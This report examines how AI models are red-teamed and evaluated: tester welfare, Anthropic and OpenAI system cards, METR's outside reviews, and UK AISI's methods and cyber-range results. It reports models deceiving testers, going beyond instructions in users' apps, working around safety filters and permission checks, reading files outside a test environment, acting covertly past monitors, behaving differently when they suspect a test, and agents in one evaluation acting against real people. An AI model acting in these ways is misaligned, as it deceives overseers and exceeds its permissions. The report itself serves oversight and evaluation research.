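"Organisational inertia" means that a red team finds few faults in an unsafe system because of how the organisation has set up its work. A university researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers already expect them. In another case, a manager told testers to avoid attacks already published online, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. That may produce more inventive attacks, but it leaves the assumption untested, and an update can reopen an old weakness.

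The paper's third term is "organisational mediocracy", in which an organisation accepts that a problem exists but fixes only the worst cases, because it wants to avoid punishment more than it wants a safe product. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought regulators were unlikely to single it out when violations were common, and that being the safest would mean a worse service for customers.

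A company with the attitude she describes has a reason to stop once it reaches a fixed pass mark of 90%. But it might do even less without one, and a regulator can at least detect a score of 80%. A minimum seems most useful for companies like hers, while a company that already tests seriously may learn little from it.

Resistance to testing is harder for a regulator to see because managers can stop an embarrassing test and still submit complete results from the required question bank. To detect this, an auditor would need a log of every exercise the red team started, including any that managers stopped, and a chance to talk to the testers without their managers present.

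### The strain on testers

The test banks cover violence and pornography, so people who judge the answers may spend days looking at disturbing material. The interviewees who worked with images and video described the heaviest burden. One said repetitive labelling of harmful content was mentally exhausting and could damage a person's health.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. An outsourced tester said his employer gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Colleagues looked after one another or kept quiet, and some felt guilty about exposing teammates to more of the material.

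The work often went to people with little power to refuse it. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At the e-commerce company, men at first did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. After some complained of its effects or left, managers gradually moved the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. The e-commerce example rests largely on one woman's account.

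Evidence from elsewhere is thin but suggests the same. Ren and colleagues cite research on social media moderators, many of whom report post-traumatic stress after long exposure to violent content. Moderators may see far more of it than most red-teamers do, so the research suggests a risk to testers but doesn't show how many are affected.

One of Ofcom's interviewees thought reviewers reach saturation after about 20 hours. If so, the 53 hours of judging in a minimum Chinese assessment should be divided among at least three people, though a company could still meet the standard with one intern doing all of it.

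The researchers mainly propose involving red-teamers from the design stage, when developers can still change a product easily and may be less hostile to criticism. They also want more research with users and the public, firmer backing from leaders, and automated tools that leave testers in control. They admit user research would add to the testers' load. These measures might reduce conflict at work, but most would do little to reduce the hours people spend looking at harmful content.

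Automation could reduce those hours, but one interviewee said that people have to label harmful examples before a program can learn to recognise them. Chinese rules also cover labelling. In 2024 TC260 required companies to give the people who label training data "adequate and reasonable time" for each task. The national standard's rules for these workers omit this requirement. Assessors now check the workers' training and exam results, and whether different people label and review the data, but they don't have to ask about the workers' hours or support.

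## Frontier developers: from pre-release tests to the published system card

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those in the United States design most of their own tests and have no equivalent of China's 2,000-question bank. They also decide which results would be too dangerous and publish a system card, a document released with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards.

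On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved badly in testing. Six weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with a joint system card. The two are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

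### What Anthropic tested, and on which version

The 5.2 card follows the pattern of the card for version 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September. The 5.1 *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's welfare, and general capabilities.

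*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the newer card section by section. Anthropic tested whether the model would run influence campaigns and whether instructions hidden in outside material could hijack it. The company also gave the model impossible tasks, looked for attempts to escape the sealed environments it runs in, and reviewed its behaviour during training and pilot use. In an automated audit, Anthropic put the model through many situations and scored the transcripts.

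Results depend on the version of the model tested as well as on the test. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at several points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In the 5.1 card, results come from the final snapshots unless Anthropic states otherwise. Anthropic tested Mythos to find out what the model can do, and Fable to find out what an ordinary user can get from it. Testing only Fable could make the model look incapable when a filter had blocked the answer.

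Anthropic ran most of the 5.1 evaluations itself. It also gave outside evaluators various versions of the model, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not, and says their input contributed to its risk ratings and launch decision. The card's section on external testing doesn't state what share of the tests outsiders ran or how much weight Anthropic gave their views. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes in the opening section of the 5.2 card, where Anthropic describes these arrangements, so the same arrangements probably applied to 5.2.

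Anthropic also hires crowdworkers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The company says its contracts include wellness standards for these workers. Most of the Chinese testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues had no such standards.

### Ten days for an outside tester

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It has tested several Claude models before release, mainly to find out how much of AI research and development they could automate. Its evaluations of three Mythos models show how much the evidence changed within a few months.

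| Model | METR's own testing | Information from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 38 of its hardest software tasks and a separate open-ended research task | A small amount |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | A few tasks, run over ten business days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Tests including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget | A questionnaire and a researcher interview |

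In June, METR (2026) could not find an upper limit to what Mythos 5 could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. In its September summary on Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic and used its own tests as a supplement. That was a reasonable response to a shortage of hard tasks, but it made the outside evaluation less independent of the company's account.

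METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 mainly on the model-training contest and on what Anthropic told it. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

METR dated those observations 23 September, 47 days before the release. In a later study, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic made later ones. A reader would need to know what changed between that snapshot and the released model before applying METR's conclusion to the latter.

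METR also had a tight timetable. Its conclusions on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 (another Anthropic model) and Mythos 5.2 date from 1 to 23 September, when some of its staff were also working on a longer study inside Anthropic. For Opus 5.5, it again had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

Anthropic didn't pay for these evaluations. METR drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. In its summary on Opus 5.5, METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. So METR's name in a system card shows that an outsider examined the model, but not that it confirmed Anthropic had followed its own rules.

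### From results to a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test its models against set thresholds for catastrophic risks and publish the findings. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

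In September Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that version 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. But because cybersecurity tests showed that the model was better at hacking than earlier ones, the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable's filters, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

For version 5.2 Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, and tentatively accepts the rating of misalignment risk as "low". He objects to the decision that the model had not crossed one of Anthropic's autonomy thresholds, since METR had just estimated that AI research inside the company was moving at about 1.9 times its earlier pace. He says Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

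A result in the 5.1 card shows how much room for judgment there is. On a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models from one another, and it measured the effect on simulated people instead of real ones.

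Both reasons are sensible. But Anthropic presumably knew before the test that the targets were simulated, and it could have said in advance how it would act on a score in that range. *Evaluation Cards* proposes such commitments. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been as critical of the test if the model had scored well below the threshold.

### Judging one reported evaluation

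*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because reports on these evaluations often left out what outsiders needed to judge their quality. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of reporting its developers consider exemplary. Companies can use it as a checklist when writing a system card, and readers can use it to assess the finished card.

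A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It notes that several companies already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Fuller public reports would let more experts check the method for mistakes.

The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, so it doesn't fit every kind of test. But it is meant to give a third party enough information to judge the quality of an evaluation, and three questions that follow from that purpose also apply to one of the human exercises in the 5.2 card: what result would have changed the decision, what the model was compared with, and whether the test brought out the model's full abilities.

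In this exercise, people used Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

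Mowshowitz writes that "we need clarity" on what kind of higher number would have triggered CB-2. The top feasibility score of 3 looks comfortably low, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have acted at 5 or at 8. The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, and it isn't obvious how much that should count if the plans still wouldn't work.

The 15 days are the graders' estimate, and the figures of 13 and 14 come from participants' opinions of what they could have done. Both are weaker evidence than results from a similar group working without the model. People may misjudge how long an unfamiliar task would take them, particularly after finishing it with help. The samples are also small. If the 16 people in the first scenario had answered independently, 13 out of 16 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 96% for the true share. Since they worked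 in teams, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

**Elicitation** is the effort to bring out a model's full abilities in a test, for example with tools, better prompts or more computing time. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If the tools hindered the model, it might do better with working ones, so a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe. The card would be more informative if Anthropic had fixed the tools and repeated part of the exercise.

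Anthropic's written assessment partly makes up for this. It reports that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but cited work of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. That explains why a team could work much faster and still produce a poor plan. Mowshowitz doubts that this modest improvement made the model dangerous, but he isn't convinced that the method would give advance warning of a model that no longer made these mistakes.

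### What happens when the model suspects a test

The most important gap in the 5.2 card may concern the alignment tests. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test could pass an audit and then behave differently for customers.

Anthropic's automated audit checked whether a model's awareness of being tested was connected to its choices or actions. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings showed such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

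cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and 5% of the rest. If it recognises 43% of them, the audit will show an overall rate of about 3.3%, while customers, whose requests are real, might see something closer to 5%. The error could also go the other way, if a model takes more risks when it believes that nothing is at stake.

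Developers could find out by running the same scenarios twice, suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness the second time, and comparing the results. More realistic scenarios would also help, though capable models may learn to recognise those as tests too.

Anthropic says in its release, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), that both versions voice suspicion of being tested more often than any of its recent models, and that it expects this problem to grow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested version 5.2, had the same problem with earlier Claude models. It found no spontaneous attempts by two of them to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

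The card also reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than earlier Claude models at acting covertly in several tests, especially when its reasoning is hidden from the software monitoring it. Anthropic argues that the model's absolute performance was still low enough to support the company's claim that it would detect harmful actions in high-stakes situations. This argument depends on the model having performed as well as it could in the tests, so it would be more convincing with a good estimate of how much evaluation awareness affected the results.

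### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on the day the Wall Street Journal revealed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

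Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help. That makes the failure more serious, because an agent that oversteps its instructions can take actions in someone's apps that are hard to reverse, whereas a chatbot might only write something unwanted.

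Feffer and colleagues found no case like this among the six exercises in their 2024 survey. Such an announcement is more credible than a favourable safety claim because it costs the company money and raises questions about its other models.

OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, though. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the announcement, so customers already had new products. The choice would have been harder for a company whose only new model had failed while a competitor was about to launch.

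OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. The quick succession could mean that the company found and fixed the cause of the deception, or that developers had worked on the particular tests the earlier model failed, which is the same risk as with China's question banks. To tell which, an auditor would need both models' scores on the original tests and on unseen ones, and the pass mark OpenAI wrote down before testing GPT-6.1.

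The case shows that test results can stop a release when senior people take them seriously, but not that they must, because OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. Staff could also still use the model inside the company after the launch was cancelled. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both within the company and for users, so the record of the release decision should also include the conditions for internal use.

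### Which developers let outsiders in

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on trial assessments of frontier risks. These companies have also given METR access to models and free compute credits. Outside testing is therefore not limited to Anthropic, but the list doesn't show how much access each company gave or how often, and a developer missing from it may use other evaluators.

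The Future of Life Institute tries to compare companies more systematically in its AI Safety Index, which has indicators for external testing before release. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight companies and found a clear gap between the top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). The gap was among the widest in risk assessment, which includes external testing.

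The institute also campaigns on how these companies should behave. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Its evidence comes largely from public documents and companies' survey answers. Readers can check much of it, but a company that tests carefully and publishes little may get a worse grade than its work deserves. The edition also came out about a year before the releases described here, a long gap given that Anthropic published three system cards in the ten weeks to 9 November 2026.

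### Companies marking their own work

The obvious objection to system cards is that the developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the scores and edits the document while hoping to sell the model. There are several replies, some better than others.

Outside testers sometimes contradict the company in public. In May 2026 METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about staff use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR was less critical of Anthropic's next report, in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were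 low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

That review drew on far more access than a ten-day test allows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, without payment. This comes to about 138 person-days, roughly the size of Ofcom's hypothetical exercise. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

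Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. This is much better than undisclosed redaction because readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they still have to trust METR's account.

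The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development is also fairly uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Other researchers can't do much to narrow the range because most of the key evidence is withheld.

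Companies also publish results that make them look bad. In the 5.1 card Anthropic reports that the model:

- gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models;
- was less honest under pressure, more often repeating claims it knew to be false when instructions told it to;
- worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in rare cases, which together with other permission breaches made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs;
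- exploited a weakness in an outside partner's test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

Anthropic also raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". These admissions make it harder to dismiss the card as marketing, and the incident at the partner shows that outside testing can turn up behaviour worth reporting. But the card doesn't show how many other bad results the company left out. A complete log of tests, like the one an auditor would need in China, would let readers judge how selective the card is.

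A cancelled launch is better evidence than an unflattering paragraph in a system card, because the company gives up something it wanted. But GPT-6.1 Astra is only one case, and OpenAI confirmed the decision after a newspaper had reported it. Outsiders cannot count the models that companies released despite similar results. Such releases are most likely to be revealed by the internal recommendations written before each launch, including the names of those who argued for a delay and managers' stated reasons for overruling them.

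## The UK AI Security Institute: testing other organisations' models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests other organisations' AI models, often before release. It has no model to sell, so it lacks a developer's reasons for wanting a good result. But it depends on developers for access to their models, and it has to keep inventing tests that are hard enough for those models.

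### A technical team inside government

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and says its structure lets it operate like a start-up within government. In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, AISI appeals to applicants mainly by offering influence, through direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with frontier developers and other governments. It also describes itself there as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks.

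The government promised the institute an additional £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even with this money, AISI may not be able to hire enough testers, because it recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the companies whose models it tests.

Developers cooperate with AISI voluntarily. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and where they are weak.

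The companies gave the same access to AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Neither institute licenses models, so a developer can release a model whatever they find.

### One test, step by step

In May 2024 AISI open-sourced Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In June 2026 it announced that it was also publishing parts of the research software behind its own tests. Any organisation can build an evaluation pipeline with Inspect. The online shop, for example, could use it to measure how often its customer-service bot reveals something about another customer.

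Its engineers start by writing a **task**, which in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the inputs, here 200 opening messages such as the courier's request. The solver specifies how the model handles each one, for instance whether it answers once or carries on a conversation and uses tools. The scorer determines whether the result counts as a failure.

The engineers then choose the model and its settings, such as randomness and maximum answer length. Inspect keeps these separate from the task, so the shop can run the same 200 openings on build 4.2 and build 4.3 and compare the results.

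The engineers connect the bot to its order-lookup tool and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the test away from the shop's real systems. They can cap the time and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. A cap limits the cost, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a higher cap. UK AISI, for example, allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. AISI has warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate models if they rely on cheaper tests, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

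The next step is to repeat each run. Inspect calls these repeats epochs. If the shop runs each opening 50 times, it gets 10,000 conversations. A report can summarise the repeats as an average success rate or as the chance of at least one success in a given number of tries. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries. The average is a better guide to the model's reliability, but the chance of at least one success is a better guide to danger when an attacker can keep trying. A report should state which figure it gives.

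The shop's address-checking script would miss a bot that mentions "the birthday present going to your neighbour at number 12", so the engineers add a language model as a second scorer.

For each run, Inspect logs the settings, every message and tool call, the score and any errors. The shop can later apply a better scorer to these logs without paying for 10,000 new conversations. It also has to keep the old bot's build, because it can't use the logs to ask that bot a new question.

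People then read some of the logs, because a score can be wrong for reasons nobody anticipated. If the lookup tool crashed in 500 conversations, the bot would have had no personal details to reveal, and the scorer would have marked all 500 as safe. Dropping them from the total is reasonable as long as the report gives the number dropped. Engineers calculate the statistics last, once they know which runs are valid.

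### What a scorer's mistakes cost

Suppose that 50 of the shop's 10,000 logs contain real failures. The scorer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No failure | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The scorer classifies 98% of the logs correctly, but more than four in five of its flags are false alarms because harmless logs outnumber failures by 199 to one. A scorer that never flagged anything would be correct 99.5% of the time. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 244 flagged logs takes about 41 hours, roughly a week's work for one person. With twenty products, each released four times a year, the organisation would need nearly two full-time reviewers for this one kind of harm.

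Reducing false alarms saves the most work. If the scorer flagged 1% of harmless logs instead of 2%, the review would take about 24 hours.

The shop could try to avoid the review by correcting the total with arithmetic:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 0.5%, which is correct. But the formula only works if the shop knows the scorer's error rates precisely. If it believed the false-alarm rate was 2.2%, it would get about 0.27%, little more than half the true rate. So when failures are rare, people have to read the flagged logs.

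The five missed failures are harder to find. A reviewer who read 300 of the unflagged logs at random would have about an 86% chance of finding none of them. A better check is to run the scorer on a separate set of human-labelled logs that includes many failures. If it catches 90 out of 100 failures, its true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%.

### How much a clean result proves

The shop's retest, with no failures in 300 attempts, put the upper bound on the failure rate near 1%. To see why, let *p* be the true chance of failure in one attempt. The chance of 300 independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5%:

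(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. With a million such conversations a year, a failure rate just under the bound would still mean almost 10,000 leaks.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and in red-teaming they often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 versions of the courier's story, run ten times each, and the bot nearly always responds to a given version in the same way. The test then gives little more information than 30 independent attempts would, and the upper bound is close to 10%. Adding new versions of the story would improve the test much more than repeating the same ones.

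AISI's short cybersecurity tasks have the same structure, with five attempts at each of 70 tasks. For a model that succeeded in 60% of the 350 attempts, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way if all the attempts were independent, and more than 11 points if the model always got the same result on a given task. The true margin lies between the two, and Inspect can allow for the grouping of attempts by task when it calculates the error.

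### When AISI's own tests went wrong

A sandbox for a powerful agent has to be much stronger than one for a customer-service bot. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and they used it to do this in a small number of runs.

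AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October it had finished the first phase of this work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its testing.

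The pause lasted weeks at a well-funded institute with more than 100 technical staff. A smaller evaluator might not have noticed the problem so soon, or had the people to fix it. An organisation that plans to test agents therefore needs security engineers and someone with authority to stop a run, as well as people who can write good tests.

### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test uses a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. In the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI stresses that, unlike in earlier ranges, it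 did not plant a way in.

The models were told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and had no human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) give the main figures.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | Solved in all 11 completed runs | Failed every run |
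| Median time per solution | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | None |
| Median cost per solution | $168 | $429 | None |

The five hours in Constantin's headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a fairer summary. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time it takes to take a test with the time it takes to write one.

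Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower bound is 76% excluding a twelfth run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short, or 66% counting that run as a failure. AISI disclosed the interrupted run, so readers can calculate the bound either way.

#### Conditions and the set-up error

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in the public versions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the results don't apply where those safeguards are working. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections and extra vetting for people who want more help with cybersecurity. AISI would have to test those protections separately to measure how much they reduce the danger.

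The simulated company was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

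AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as an intruder who already had a foothold. The next version will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

This error weakens any claim that the models broke in from outside, but it affects the finding that they could take over the research systems from a foothold much less. It presumably helped all three models, so it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the other two succeeded. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

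#### What the result supports

OpenAI puts a model in its top cyber category, "Critical", if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

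AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are relevant mainly to the second condition. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. It is debatable whether Zero Energy counts as well defended, because it had no security staff and some features were disabled. But the NCSC had reviewed the design and nobody had planted an attack route, so the evidence for the rating is fairly strong. The evidence comes from only one network, and it provides little indication of whether the models could avoid detection on a real one.

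AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap on AISI's short tasks, so the model might have looked harmless under that cap.

Outside bodies rarely confirm a developer's rating of its own model, and here the rating was unflattering. AISI tested the pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and AISI's report came out two weeks later.

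#### Where the effort went

At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in model usage. Runs of those lengths could not have fitted into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several copies of the range at once. The main expense was the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range.

AISI expected the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for much longer. Two models have now solved it every time, so AISI can still use it to compare their speed and cost, but not to find out whether one can do something the other can't. METR had a similar shortage of hard tasks when it tested Anthropic's models. AISI plans to use the range on other companies' models, which will spread the cost, but AISI will also need to have the next range ready sooner.

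### Access, information and time

An outside evaluator's results depend heavily on what the developer provides. Only OpenAI, for example, could give AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. The terms of access vary so much that evaluations are hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to describe access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
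|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning; use versions from different stages of training and one without safety training; switch filters off | Topics included in and excluded from training, standing instructions, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, and see word probabilities and filter scores | Also a detailed account of internal testing methods, and settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
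| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and examine the filters directly | Also detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice. The levels are the researchers' reading of that code. They worked from public documents, so companies may be giving evaluators more than the researchers knew about.

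Deeper access to a model can make a test more sensitive. If a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only send prompts has about a 74% chance of missing it in 300 tries. An evaluator who can see word probabilities can calculate the chance of that reply directly, but only for wordings they think to check. Retraining can reveal abilities that a model's refusals normally hide. Some faults, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off), are very hard to find from answers alone.

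Information from the developer helps evaluators interpret a model's behaviour. If a model fails a task, its standing instructions may show whether it lacked the ability or had been told to refuse. A developer that shares very little may only confirm that nothing in its own results contradicts the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. Full transcripts would let the evaluator check this directly.

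#### Why developers hold back

Charnock and colleagues describe several security risks in giving outsiders more:

- word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and access to its internals might let someone reconstruct part of it;
- a leaked record of how testers got past the filters would help attackers;
- a dishonest evaluator could use an unfiltered model to commit a crime;
- people who test models for several companies may carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

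Supervising evaluators also takes up staff time, often just before a launch.

The researchers think companies can manage most of this. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a restricted connection, with temporary accounts and a record of everything they do. Confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms, which other industries already use, can protect documents. The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" of frontier developers. AL3 is less certain because, by January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model, and some of the privacy technology was still too slow or awkward for routine use.

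Developers have a better argument for caution since the August incident, which showed that even a government institute can lose control of a test. But the agents acted against outsiders, and AISI did not report a leak of any company's secrets. Developers could reasonably ask evaluators to prove that their environments are secure before sending them an unfiltered model. The incident is a weaker reason to withhold documents or word probabilities.

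#### Time is often the tightest limit

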